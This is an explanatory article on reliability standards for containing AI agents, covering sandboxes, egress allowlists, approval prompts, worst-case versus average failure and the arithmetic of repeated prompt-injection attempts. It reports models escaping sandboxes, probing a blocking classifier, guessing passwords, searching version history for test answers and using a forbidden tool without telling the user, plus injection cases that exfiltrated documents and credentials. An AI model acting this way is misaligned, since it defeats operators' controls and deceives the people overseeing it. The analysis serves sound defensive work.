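# Why security controls must hold in the worst case: reliability targets for containing AI agents

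## What does it mean for a security control to hold in the worst case?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. Given a goal in ordinary language, it chooses an action, looks at the result and repeats until it has finished. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes agents from models that only reply to prompts by their planning, persistent memory and ability to act on digital or physical surroundings. Those abilities also make mistakes more serious, because a reader can ignore a bad answer, but a database that an agent deletes may be impossible to recover.

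Containment is everything outside the model that limits what an agent can reach or change. The people who build it come from machine learning and security, and each field has its own exact definitions of reliability. Machine-learning engineers usually measure the share of cases a system handles correctly, and they consider 99% a good score. Security engineers consider a control that fails 1% of the time weak, because they assume someone will look for the cases it handles wrongly.

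### A coding agent behind two kinds of control

A coding agent that fixes bugs in a program, for example, might have a shell, where it can run the commands a programmer would type. It might also have a folder with the project's files and network access to one site, which supplies software packages.

A sandbox is an execution environment that separates the agent's code from the host computer and the network. It can be a process sandbox (the operating system restricts a single program), a container (a group of programs gets its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system) or a virtual machine (the programs run on a simulated computer with its own kernel). Here the sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project folder. It also includes an egress control, which limits where traffic may go by using an allowlist with one entry. *Toward Securing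 AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox is effective only if every relevant effect passes through it. In IronClaw, an agent system the paper describes, tools run inside a restricted environment when the agent calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server.

In permission control, a rule, a model or a person allows or refuses a particular action. For example, the coding agent might have to ask before it contacts a second site. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes the same two controls as a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask.

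Each family makes up for a weakness in the other. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when Codex for Windows had no sandbox, users either approved nearly every command, even reads, or gave the agent full access. Constant approval wears people out. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as prompts piled up. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the 93% is not an error rate. A sandbox that allowed writes in the workspace and denied network access by default cut the prompts by 84%.

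The folder limit is an enforced boundary. It makes writing elsewhere impossible as long as its own code, configuration and assumptions are sound. This condition is hard to meet because the boundary depends on its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must be correct for it to hold. For a container, that includes the host's kernel. Any part of this base could contain a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Configuration matters just as much, since OpenAI offers a Codex setting that removes the filesystem and network boundaries altogether.

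A probabilistic control, by contrast, makes a bad action less likely but has a miss rate above zero even when it works as designed. Training, classifiers and human approval are all probabilistic controls.

### Average, worst case and budget

F(x) is the probability that a control fails on input x. The input might be a single command, a web page that the agent reads, or a sequence of actions. We use a probability because some controls can treat the same input differently each time. For example, a person may refuse a request on Monday and approve it on Tuesday. For a fixed rule, F(x) is always 0 or 1.

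Average-case reliability is the share of cases that a control handles correctly when the cases come from a stated distribution D:

average-case reliability = 1 − E[F(x)], where x follows D

The worst case is the largest failure chance anywhere in the set X of allowed inputs:

worst-case failure = max F(x), over all x in X

A worst-case guarantee is a claim that holds for every x in X, including those an adversary would choose. Usually the claim is that F(x) is zero.

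The average depends heavily on D. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a file-system task in 150 simulated episodes. In 39 of them they used prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that is meant to make it follow someone else's instructions. With only the model's own training to prevent harm, the agent did harm in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes and in none of the rest. Its average-case reliability was about 79% across all 150 episodes, but the same model would score 100% on a distribution without attacks and about 21% on one made up entirely of attacks.

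Suppose a filter in front of the coding agent's shell is meant to block commands that would send the project's files away. There are a million possible commands, all equally likely, and the filter fails on exactly one. Its average failure rate is one in a million, which makes it 99.9999% reliable, but its worst-case failure rate is 1, because anyone who knows the bad command gets through every time. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, since a tester who tries 10,000 different random commands has only a 1% chance of hitting that one.

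Real controls show the same gap, though less neatly. Anthropic reports that single attacks on a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the exercise gives an estimate of 96% for F(x) at one well-chosen x.

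The plain worst case has a weakness of its own, which is that it treats a flaw anyone could find in a minute like one that would take a century of searching. Cryptographers have a standard in between. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, measure an encryption scheme by the greatest advantage over guessing that any adversary can gain within stated resources, such as computing time and the number of queries. Carried over to containment:

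budgeted failure = max Pr[A defeats the control], over all attackers A with budget b

The definition limits attackers' resources but not their strategy. Bellare and Rogaway write in their textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Functions* that "security is a function of the resources invested by an attacker." For the old cipher DES, they conjecture a bound on an attacker's success with two terms, one that grows with computing time divided by 2^55 and one that grows with the number of queries divided by 2^40. For its successor AES, both divisors are 2^128. A reader can use such a formula to calculate the bound for an attacker with given resources.

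For the filter, an attacker who knows nothing and can try a thousand different commands succeeds with probability 0.1%, but one who already knows the right command needs only one try. The budget therefore has to limit what attackers know as well as how many tries they get. Otherwise, the maximum over "all attackers" includes one who already has the answer. Ciphers avoid this problem by using a random secret key that the attacker doesn't have, but a fixed flaw in a widely used filter has no such protection. Bellare and Rogaway give a parallel example from cryptography, a keyed function that returns all zeros on the all-zero input, whatever the key. An attacker can distinguish it from a random function almost every time with one query, even if the key stays secret.

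Security tests usually assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack after each failure. On the benchmark where single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, Anthropic reports a success rate of 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Both figures approximate budgeted failure rates, but they are strictly lower bounds, because they cover only the attacks that somebody tried, while a budgeted failure rate is defined by the best attack the budget allows.

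### What worst-case protection costs

In machine learning, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that training against worst-case perturbations lowers ordinary accuracy and overcompensates for rare events. The paper compares a classifier's standard risk, which is its expected loss over the data, with its adversarial risk, which is the expected loss when each example first undergoes the worst perturbation from an allowed set. Adversarial risk still averages over examples, so it is only partly a worst case in the sense used here. The paper proposes tolerating failure on a small fraction ρ of the perturbations.

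That trade seems reasonable for image classifiers, which they tested, but it works badly for containment. With ρ set at one in a million, the filter above would get a perfect score even though the attacker will use the command it is allowed to miss.

The complaint about cost does apply here, and Baheri and Wei provide some evidence of its size. They placed a filter between an agent and its tools, and defined risk as the highest probability of harm that any method of picking the next action could produce while obeying the filter. They built five filters from the same 4,000 logged episodes of a well-behaved scripted agent, which never took either of the two dangerous routes through the simulated file system.

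Four of the five filters had a certified risk of zero, but two of them gave no protection against an adversary. One treated the logs as a complete record of the system, so it assigned zero probability to any hazard missing from them. The other's certificate covered only the agent that had produced the logs. Under both, the well-behaved agent completed its task 99% of the time, and an adversarial controller caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an action with no record as maximally uncertain. Under this filter, the adversary never caused harm, and the well-behaved agent still succeeded 99% of the time. It forbade 4.2% of the available combinations of state and action. A cruder rule, which forbade any combination that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs, was also safe but ruled out 80.2% of them. A filter that always halts is perfectly safe, but it prevents the agent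 from completing its task.

So worst-case protection can require little sacrifice, at least in a toy environment with six tools, where the designers know every possible outcome of a tool call. It is much harder to achieve when the agent has a general-purpose shell.

### Who chooses the input

The right standard depends on how x comes about. Anthropic groups threats to an agent's controls into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

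User misuse includes both carelessness and malice, and the two risks need to be measured differently. A careless programmer who tells the coding agent to run a destructive command isn't looking for a gap in the controls, so an average over realistic use describes that risk fairly well. The average is a poor measure of the risk from a malicious user, who does look for gaps.

External attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network access. They may use prompt injection, for instance by planting instructions in a package that the coding agent downloads, or they may attack the surrounding software in conventional ways. They choose x deliberately, and many can try again if an attempt fails.

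Model misbehaviour, a harmful action that nobody asked for, is the awkward case. An agent can misbehave without aiming to cause damage. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. An agent that keeps trying commands until one works is selecting inputs for their effect, so if a control blocks its first five attempts, it tries a sixth. Anthropic also notes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. If that is right, a reliability figure measured with last year's model may not apply to this year's, because D has changed.

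Designers often don't specify what a control must withstand. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 review of permission systems for agents, found that nearly every system it covered addressed only misbehaviour caused by prompt injection or by hallucination, in which the model makes things up. Five had no explicit threat model, which is a statement of whom or what the system must withstand. Without one, a claim that a control holds in the worst case is empty, because it doesn't specify what the control holds against.

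### What a claim rests on

Two teams can make the same promise about the coding agent on very different grounds. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank safety claims by the set of scenarios they cover:

- An empirical claim covers a finite list of tested inputs: none of our 500 attacks got a file out of the folder.
- A distributional claim covers an assumed distribution: if commands resemble the ones our users send, fewer than one in 10,000 will get a file out.
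- A universal claim covers every value of the action type, the full list of actions that the agent's software interface accepts: no action the agent can issue will get a file out.

The one-in-a-million filter would very likely pass the empirical test and would comfortably satisfy the distributional claim, but not the universal one. The claims also differ in kind, which the ranking doesn't show: a distributional claim covers more inputs than an empirical one but permits some of them to fail.

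Moon and Varshney class red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) as empirical, and training methods as distributional at best. They class their own method, a machine-checked proof about the software between the model and the outside world, as universal. They class ordinary sandboxing as empirical even though it enforces a boundary, because the label describes the evidence for a control, and engineers audit and test kernels and sandboxes but seldom prove them correct. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a flaw that was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it should not have had. Throughout that time, a program could have escaped from a container that passed every test its operators ran.

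The universal claim covers only the actions in the interface, not effects that bypass it, such as a hardware fault. It is also less informative when those actions are broad. If one of them is "run any shell command", as it is for the coding agent, a proof about the interface leaves open most of what the command may do.

### One control and the whole system

So far we have assessed whether a single control holds. Whether the agent does harm depends on the whole system, so the agent can do harm even when that control holds, or do none when the control fails.

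A control can fail without causing harm. Suppose the filter misses a command that would send the project's files to a stranger's server. The egress control still blocks the connection, because the server isn't on the allowlist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes sandboxes, file restrictions and egress policies as a backstop for when monitoring fails. These controls also limit the blast radius, the most damage that can follow if a control fails.

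A control can also allow harm while doing exactly what its designers specified. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had an allowlist that included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that same service. The egress control allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Judged against its specification, the control had a failure rate of zero, even though it let the documents out. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as granting access to every function at that address. The coding agent's package site could pose the same risk if it accepts uploads as well as downloads.

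Disputes about reliability often confuse the reliability of a single control with that of the whole system. For example, a classifier that approves commands in Claude Code misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions. A critic can fairly call that a poor security control, and Anthropic can fairly reply that the classifier is one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it. Neither statement gives the probability that a user loses data, which depends on whether the sandbox blocks the actions the classifier misses.

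A claim about the whole system needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must cover how the controls interact, especially common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several controls at once. If the coding agent's filter and its egress control both run on the host's kernel, a single kernel flaw can disable both, however well each performed when tested alone.

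## Why is a high success rate not enough for a security control?

Security engineers distrust high success rates for four reasons. Attackers choose what a control has to handle, they can usually try again easily, they can share whatever works, and some of the harm is permanent. These reasons predate AI agents; researchers worked them out between 1973 and 1995 for shared mainframes, cash machines and satellite television.

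### The attacker chooses the input

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". One of its examples is an airline booking system in which a boarding agent may print the passenger list but a reservation agent may not. The airline can show that the boarding agent's permission works by printing a list. But to show that a reservation agent can never get one, it would have to anticipate every way of getting the list, including those its programmers created by accident.

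Everyday use reveals little about routes to unauthorised access, because ordinary users don't try them. Saltzer and Schroeder report that testers who attacked many of the general-purpose systems of the time always managed to write programs that gained unauthorised access. Saltzer and Schroeder also did not classify a feature as security if it only prevented mistakes. Such a feature may stop accidents so well that any remaining breach is probably deliberate, but security is meant to prevent deliberate breaches.

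Twenty years later, *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gave the distinction its best-known form by contrasting two imaginary machines. A program on Murphy's computer has to survive random errors and mistakes, as Schneier (2001) explains in the foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*. Satan's computer is a network under an opponent's control, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In ordinary work, a control's weakness causes failures about as often as the inputs that trigger it happen to come up, but an opponent supplies those inputs on purpose.

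Anderson and Needham's evidence came from cryptographic protocols, which are short exchanges, typically of two to five messages, that let computers prove their identity or agree on a secret key. One protocol from 1982 had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, even though protocols this short look easy to get right. Another, which Needham had designed with Schroeder in 1978, had one that went unnoticed for 17 years. Both protocols work as long as everyone follows the rules, so no number of honest runs would have exposed either flaw.

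An attacker can also use routes that nobody thinks of as inputs or outputs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. A company that lets an agent work on its files has much the same problem. Closing off files and messages isn't enough, because the program could encode information in the bill for its services, which the owner also sees. It could even vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. He pointed out that a suitable code can get the message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero, so a faint signal slows the leak but doesn't prevent it.

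To confine a program, a designer must list and block every channel through which it could leak data, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program from calling any other program. He considered this quite impractical, and it would be just as impractical for an agent, which works by calling tools. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much data a covert channel can carry.

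Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles, including two that bear directly on an attacker's freedom to choose where to attack. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown, because an attacker needs only one unchecked path. The reference monitor, a checkpoint that every access must pass, rests on the same idea. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small. Normal use doesn't reveal security flaws, so someone has to find them by reading the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little code.

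Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, which makes mistakes safer and easier to notice. If the coding agent's operators forget to list a command that its shell filter should block, the filter lets it through, and probably nobody notices until an attacker uses it. But if they leave a website the agent needs off the allowlist, the agent can't reach it, and a programmer complains the same day. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

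Test results for current models show how much an attacker can gain by choosing the route. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how the company tested the model, also gives prompt-injection results for other Claude models. Without added safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 was 0.45% in coding tasks, 0.82% when it operated a computer through its graphical interface and 29.7% in a web browser. The attacks differed from test to test, so part of the gap may come from their quality. Still, an average would misrepresent all three results, and an attacker who had read the card would target the browser. Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped all 1,290 browser attempts against Mythos 5.

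### Attempts add up

Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in less than half a second. They warn that the calculation often fails because many mechanisms can't be defeated by systematic search. An attacker then has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

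Probabilistic controls are more like the password, since an attacker can wear them down by repetition. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

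If a control stops 99.9% of attacks, each attempt has a probability p of 0.1% of succeeding. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once, and one who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the control stops only 99%, 100 attempts are enough for a 63% chance. In general, when p is small, an attacker has about a 63% chance after 1/p attempts and even odds after about 0.69/p. As long as n × p is well below one, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is close to n × p, so ten times as many attempts mean about ten times the risk.

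Large-scale use has the same effect even if nobody is attacking. If a control fails once in a million runs and a company makes 1,000 runs a day, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 31%. To keep that chance below 1% at that volume, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 36 million.

Yao (2025) calculates in *The Alignment Trap* that an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and errs once in a billion decisions will make a mistake every 11.6 days on average, or about 31 a year. Yao counts every mistake as a catastrophe, which is far too harsh for most decisions. But the arithmetic is correct, and it shows that an error rate that would seem tiny for a person can mean frequent mistakes in a fast system.

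### How the formula compares with measured attacks

Published results let us test the strong assumption that attempts are independent. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs prompt-injection benchmarks that count how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for one older model. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 by number of attempts, taken from Anthropic's system card. The table compares these and later figures with the formula's predictions for the same single-attempt rate. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

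| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% | Anthropic |
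| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |

Every reported figure is lower than the one the formula gives. Rounding could explain the difference for Opus 4.7, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 attempts. Rounding can't explain the large gaps for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

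The likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against one target in ten, and none succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is 0.1%, as for Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts on each target, an attacker will have broken into 6.3% of them, compared with 9.5% if every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success. More attempts can't raise the figure above 10%. The attempts aren't independent, because a long run of failures makes it more likely that the target is one of the nine.

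In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, for example, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. If every attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. In coding, where 0.56% of attempts succeeded, the successes were more spread out. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with the 27 expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

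The formula therefore overstates the danger to most targets, but a few are in more danger than the average rate suggests. A company whose set-up resembles the one weak scenario faces an attacker who needs about 13 tries, not 185. Attackers who can choose between companies will also focus on those where their attempts succeed, which makes the lower totals much less reassuring.

Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts. If p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 46%, nearly five times what the formula gives for a constant 0.1%. Opus 4.7's 5–6% comes from adaptive attempts, so it probably reflects both effects, but the two published numbers aren't enough to separate them.

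The 15-attempt figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't account for attackers who adapt. They come from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that people had found in a competition and that worked on many models. Researchers who let attackers adapt to a particular defence have repeatedly broken defences that did well against fixed sets. Anthropic warns about this in the same system card and therefore also runs adaptive tests. It considers those tests harsh because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up. But the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5, so searching for attacks directly on Opus 5 might have found more.

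Alderson, who writes about software on his own website, uses the Opus 5 result to dispute an Anthropic employee's claim that prompt injection is largely solved in practice. From the 2% success rate within 15 attempts, he infers that an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average. If attempts are independent, that rate implies about a 0.135% chance of success per attempt, which gives a median of about 515 attempts and a mean of about 740. His 500 is therefore close to the median, though it is exactly the mean if we start from the card's single-attempt rate of 0.2%. Targets fail so unevenly that the choice between these figures hardly matters. All of them are in the hundreds, and a program can easily make that many attempts.

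Alderson compares this with attacks that recover an AES encryption key by timing a computer's memory. Those attacks took hundreds of millions of measurements, and manufacturers still released new hardware to stop them. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a stolen key exposes everything encrypted with it, while a successful injection may cause only one bad action. But it shows how difficult an attack must be before security engineers stop worrying about it.

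Repeated attempts help an attacker much less if failures can lead to a lockout. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of shutting the attacker out permanently. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then p / (p + (1 − p) × d). With p at 0.1%, it is about 9% if d is 1%, and about 1% if d is 10%. Cash machines depend on lockouts. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, but a thief who loses the card after three wrong guesses has a 0.03% chance of finding the right one.

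Anthropic also notes that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. This helps only if someone sees the failures and stops the attacker. A failed prompt injection may be just a web page that an agent read and ignored, and an attacker who loses one account can often open another. Staff also have to act on the warning. Alderson points out that the company's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that staff let the run continue.

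### A working attack spreads

A flaw that takes years to find can take minutes to exploit once somebody shares it. Anderson and Needham describe a British bank whose cash machines checked a customer's PIN without checking that it belonged to the account on the card. A criminal discovered this and taught others to exploit it. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials before bad publicity forced the bank to change its system. In satellite television, a subscriber could post a record of a valid card's messages on the internet, and other people could use it to unscramble programmes they had recorded. Attacks on pay-television systems cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

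The typical attacker's skill is therefore a poor guide to what a control must withstand. Most of the bank's thieves exploited a flaw they could never have found themselves.

Prompt injection spreads particularly easily because the attacker doesn't have to deliver it to each victim. According to Anthropic, a single piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page. If 100,000 agents read it and 0.2% of them obey, the attacker gets 200 victims with one page. Many of those agents will also run on the same model, so an attack that works well on that model has already overcome the hardest obstacle to compromising all of them.

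Attacks also transfer between models. Gray Swan's newer benchmark consists of attacks that transferred, and the automated attacker that broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5 had learned on older models. An attack can also persist between sessions. Anthropic warns that injected text in an agent's long-term memory or project files will load every time the agent starts.

Even discussing an attack can spread it. After the exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the conversation to show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

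Publicity also helps defenders, because they can fix a known flaw for every user at once. How much it helps depends on the fix. The old trick stopped working when the bank began checking every withdrawal online. Training a model to resist a known injection only makes that injection less likely to succeed, and the attacker can keep varying the wording. By Alderson's standard, a patch for a known flaw has to work every time.

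### Damage that nobody can undo

A 1% error rate is tolerable in many uses of machine learning because somebody can correct the errors. If the coding agent breaks a program, the programmer restores the previous version, so the company can judge the agent by how often this happens. But if the agent publishes a customer database, no later success makes up for it. The company therefore has to consider the chance that this ever happens, and the n in the formula has to cover every run for as long as the company uses the agent.

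Leaks are especially bad because the victim may not find out. Lampson observed that a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign, whereas the customer of a program that does its job badly has the wrong results as evidence. Similarly, Anthropic writes that once an injection has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore checks what tools return before the agent reads it, even though the check adds delay and catches only some attacks.

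Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of break-ins could replace prevention. If an army knows that the enemy has seen its battle plan, it can draw up another. Their everyday example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They found that computer designers rarely used this approach, because breaking in usually causes no physical damage and a clever intruder can alter the records. An agent's operators can keep the logs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them, but that doesn't help if a theft looks like normal work.

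Designers can make some harm reversible. Anthropic lets users of Claude Cowork give the agent a folder where it can read and write files but not delete them. Backups and a waiting period before large payments serve the same purpose. For actions that a user can easily reverse, an average error rate is a reasonable guide, and a control that works 99% of the time may be adequate. But backups and similar measures can't bring back data that has left the sandbox. Gray Swan's newer benchmark focuses on irreversible harm: data theft, data destruction, system compromise and payments the user didn't intend.

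### Does an agent without malice count as an adversary?

The classic texts assume a person who wants to get past the control. An agent that is only trying to finish its task doesn't fit that description. If it never looks for weak spots, its operators might need to know only the control's average failure rate.

*The Alignment Trap* makes a strong argument that a high success rate is not enough. Yao writes that a highly capable AI is a powerful optimiser, so it looks for inputs that best serve its objective rather than drawing them at random. If that objective differs from what people want, the system will seek out edge cases and exploit the limits placed on it, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario." Greater capability increases both the possible damage and the system's skill at finding rare failures.

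A simple model shows how an agent can get past a control without malice. Suppose an agent tries routes to its goal in random order and stops at the first one that works. One route in ten is legitimate and works, and one in a thousand works by going through a gap in the controls. The agent will use the gap about 1% of the time. Now suppose the legitimate routes disappear, perhaps because the task is impossible or because a control blocks something it should allow. If the agent keeps going until it succeeds, it will use the gap every time, even though neither its intentions nor the control has changed.

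Anthropic found behaviour like this when it monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 before release, along with some tests. In one case, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change that an early version of the model had submitted. The model ran the classifier itself and tested parts of the input until it found what had triggered the block, as an adaptive attacker would have done. Another time, a test accidentally logged an early version out of a service, and it tried common passwords before finding another way in that someone had left open. Saltzer and Schroeder use password guessing as their example of an attack.

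A nearly finished version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a tool that its instructions had forbidden for that purpose. It recalled the rule, rationalized that the rule didn't apply, and didn't tell the user what it had done. The model didn't set out to do damage in any of these cases, and the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions.

Most agents never look for a way out, which is hard to reconcile with Yao's claim that every deployment becomes a worst case. Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. Yao's argument also depends on the system's objective conflicting with human values, and it doesn't account for agents usually stopping once they have done their job. Rule-breaking also doesn't simply increase with capability. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 was much less reckless than earlier models,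 though it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

Even a low rate of attempts can lead to a breach, however, because agents run so often. The chance of a breach in one run is the chance that the agent tries to get round the controls, multiplied by the chance that they fail when it does. If these are 0.01% and 1%, the result is one in a million. At 1,000 runs a day, that again gives a 31% chance of at least one breach in a year. The real figure could be higher, because Anthropic counted single responses, and one run can contain many. If a run had 100 responses and the true rate were close to 0.01% for each, about 1% of runs would include an attempt, and a company with 1,000 runs a day could expect a breach about every ten days. The count also includes only the attempts that the monitoring caught. However, not every breach does harm,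 and the 1% for the controls is only an assumption.

The attempts probably aren't spread evenly either. In each of the cases above, the agent had run into an obstacle, such as a false alarm, a lost login or a page it couldn't open. An average over all responses will therefore understate the risk in tasks where the agent often gets stuck. A control with many false alarms may also provoke some of the behaviour it is meant to stop.

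It makes sense to design a boundary as if a capable agent were an adversary with limited resources. The agent can search for weaknesses and adapt, which makes average success rates misleading. When an early version of Opus 5 tried a known trick to reach the web from inside its sandbox, the attempt failed because the sandbox didn't have the flaw the trick relied on, and the agent's motives made no difference.

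An intruder's motives do affect the likely damage. A thief who gets into a database takes the most valuable records, while an agent that gets in to finish a task will probably take only what the task needs. The agent also has no reason to share the method with criminals or to come back the next day. Operators can rely on this difference only while the agent is pursuing its user's goal. If it reads web pages, emails or files from strangers, a successful prompt injection can replace that goal with an attacker's, and the agent will then search for the most damaging action as skillfully as it fixes bugs.

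## Which controls on an AI agent set a hard limit, and which only lower the odds?

A company that lets an agent work on its files may rely on eight or more controls. Some influence what the agent chooses to do, and others limit what its actions can achieve. Security staff need to know what makes each control fail, and whether a failure is bad luck or a flaw that anyone can keep exploiting until someone fixes it.

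### Training and instructions

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and to respect limits. The company that deploys the agent adds a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's request, such as an order not to read files outside the project folder. Training and the system prompt both make a bad action less likely, but the agent's tools can still carry it out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* looks at agents that keep their security rules in text files. Only the model applies those rules, so later text can override them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells customers in its documentation for managed agents that model behaviour is not a security control.

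The same model can obey a rule on one run and break it on the next, so failures are a matter of chance. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested how often Anthropic's models leave a sandbox when they can. They gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful for the task outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), gives the range as 21–32% across more than 1,700 scenarios. The rate fell to about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules.

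A few lines of text make a large difference here, and operators have little reason not to write them. But the gain depends on the model. Mythos 5, an older model, reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios even with the rules in its prompt, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

Behaviour also changes from one version to the next. Clubic reports that, without the added rules, Mythos 5 misused what it found outside in 25.8% of scenarios, in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The figure was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and three other recent models. Anthropic credits part of the fall to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that this doesn't fully explain the result for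 Mythos 5.2. The newer models also suspected a test more often, in 43–67% of scenarios compared with 29–36% for the two older ones. Some of their restraint might therefore disappear in real work, though the researchers can't tell. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so the rates don't estimate how often such misuse happens in ordinary use.

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the Astra version tested was a pre-release one with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the figures describe the model rather than the finished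 product.

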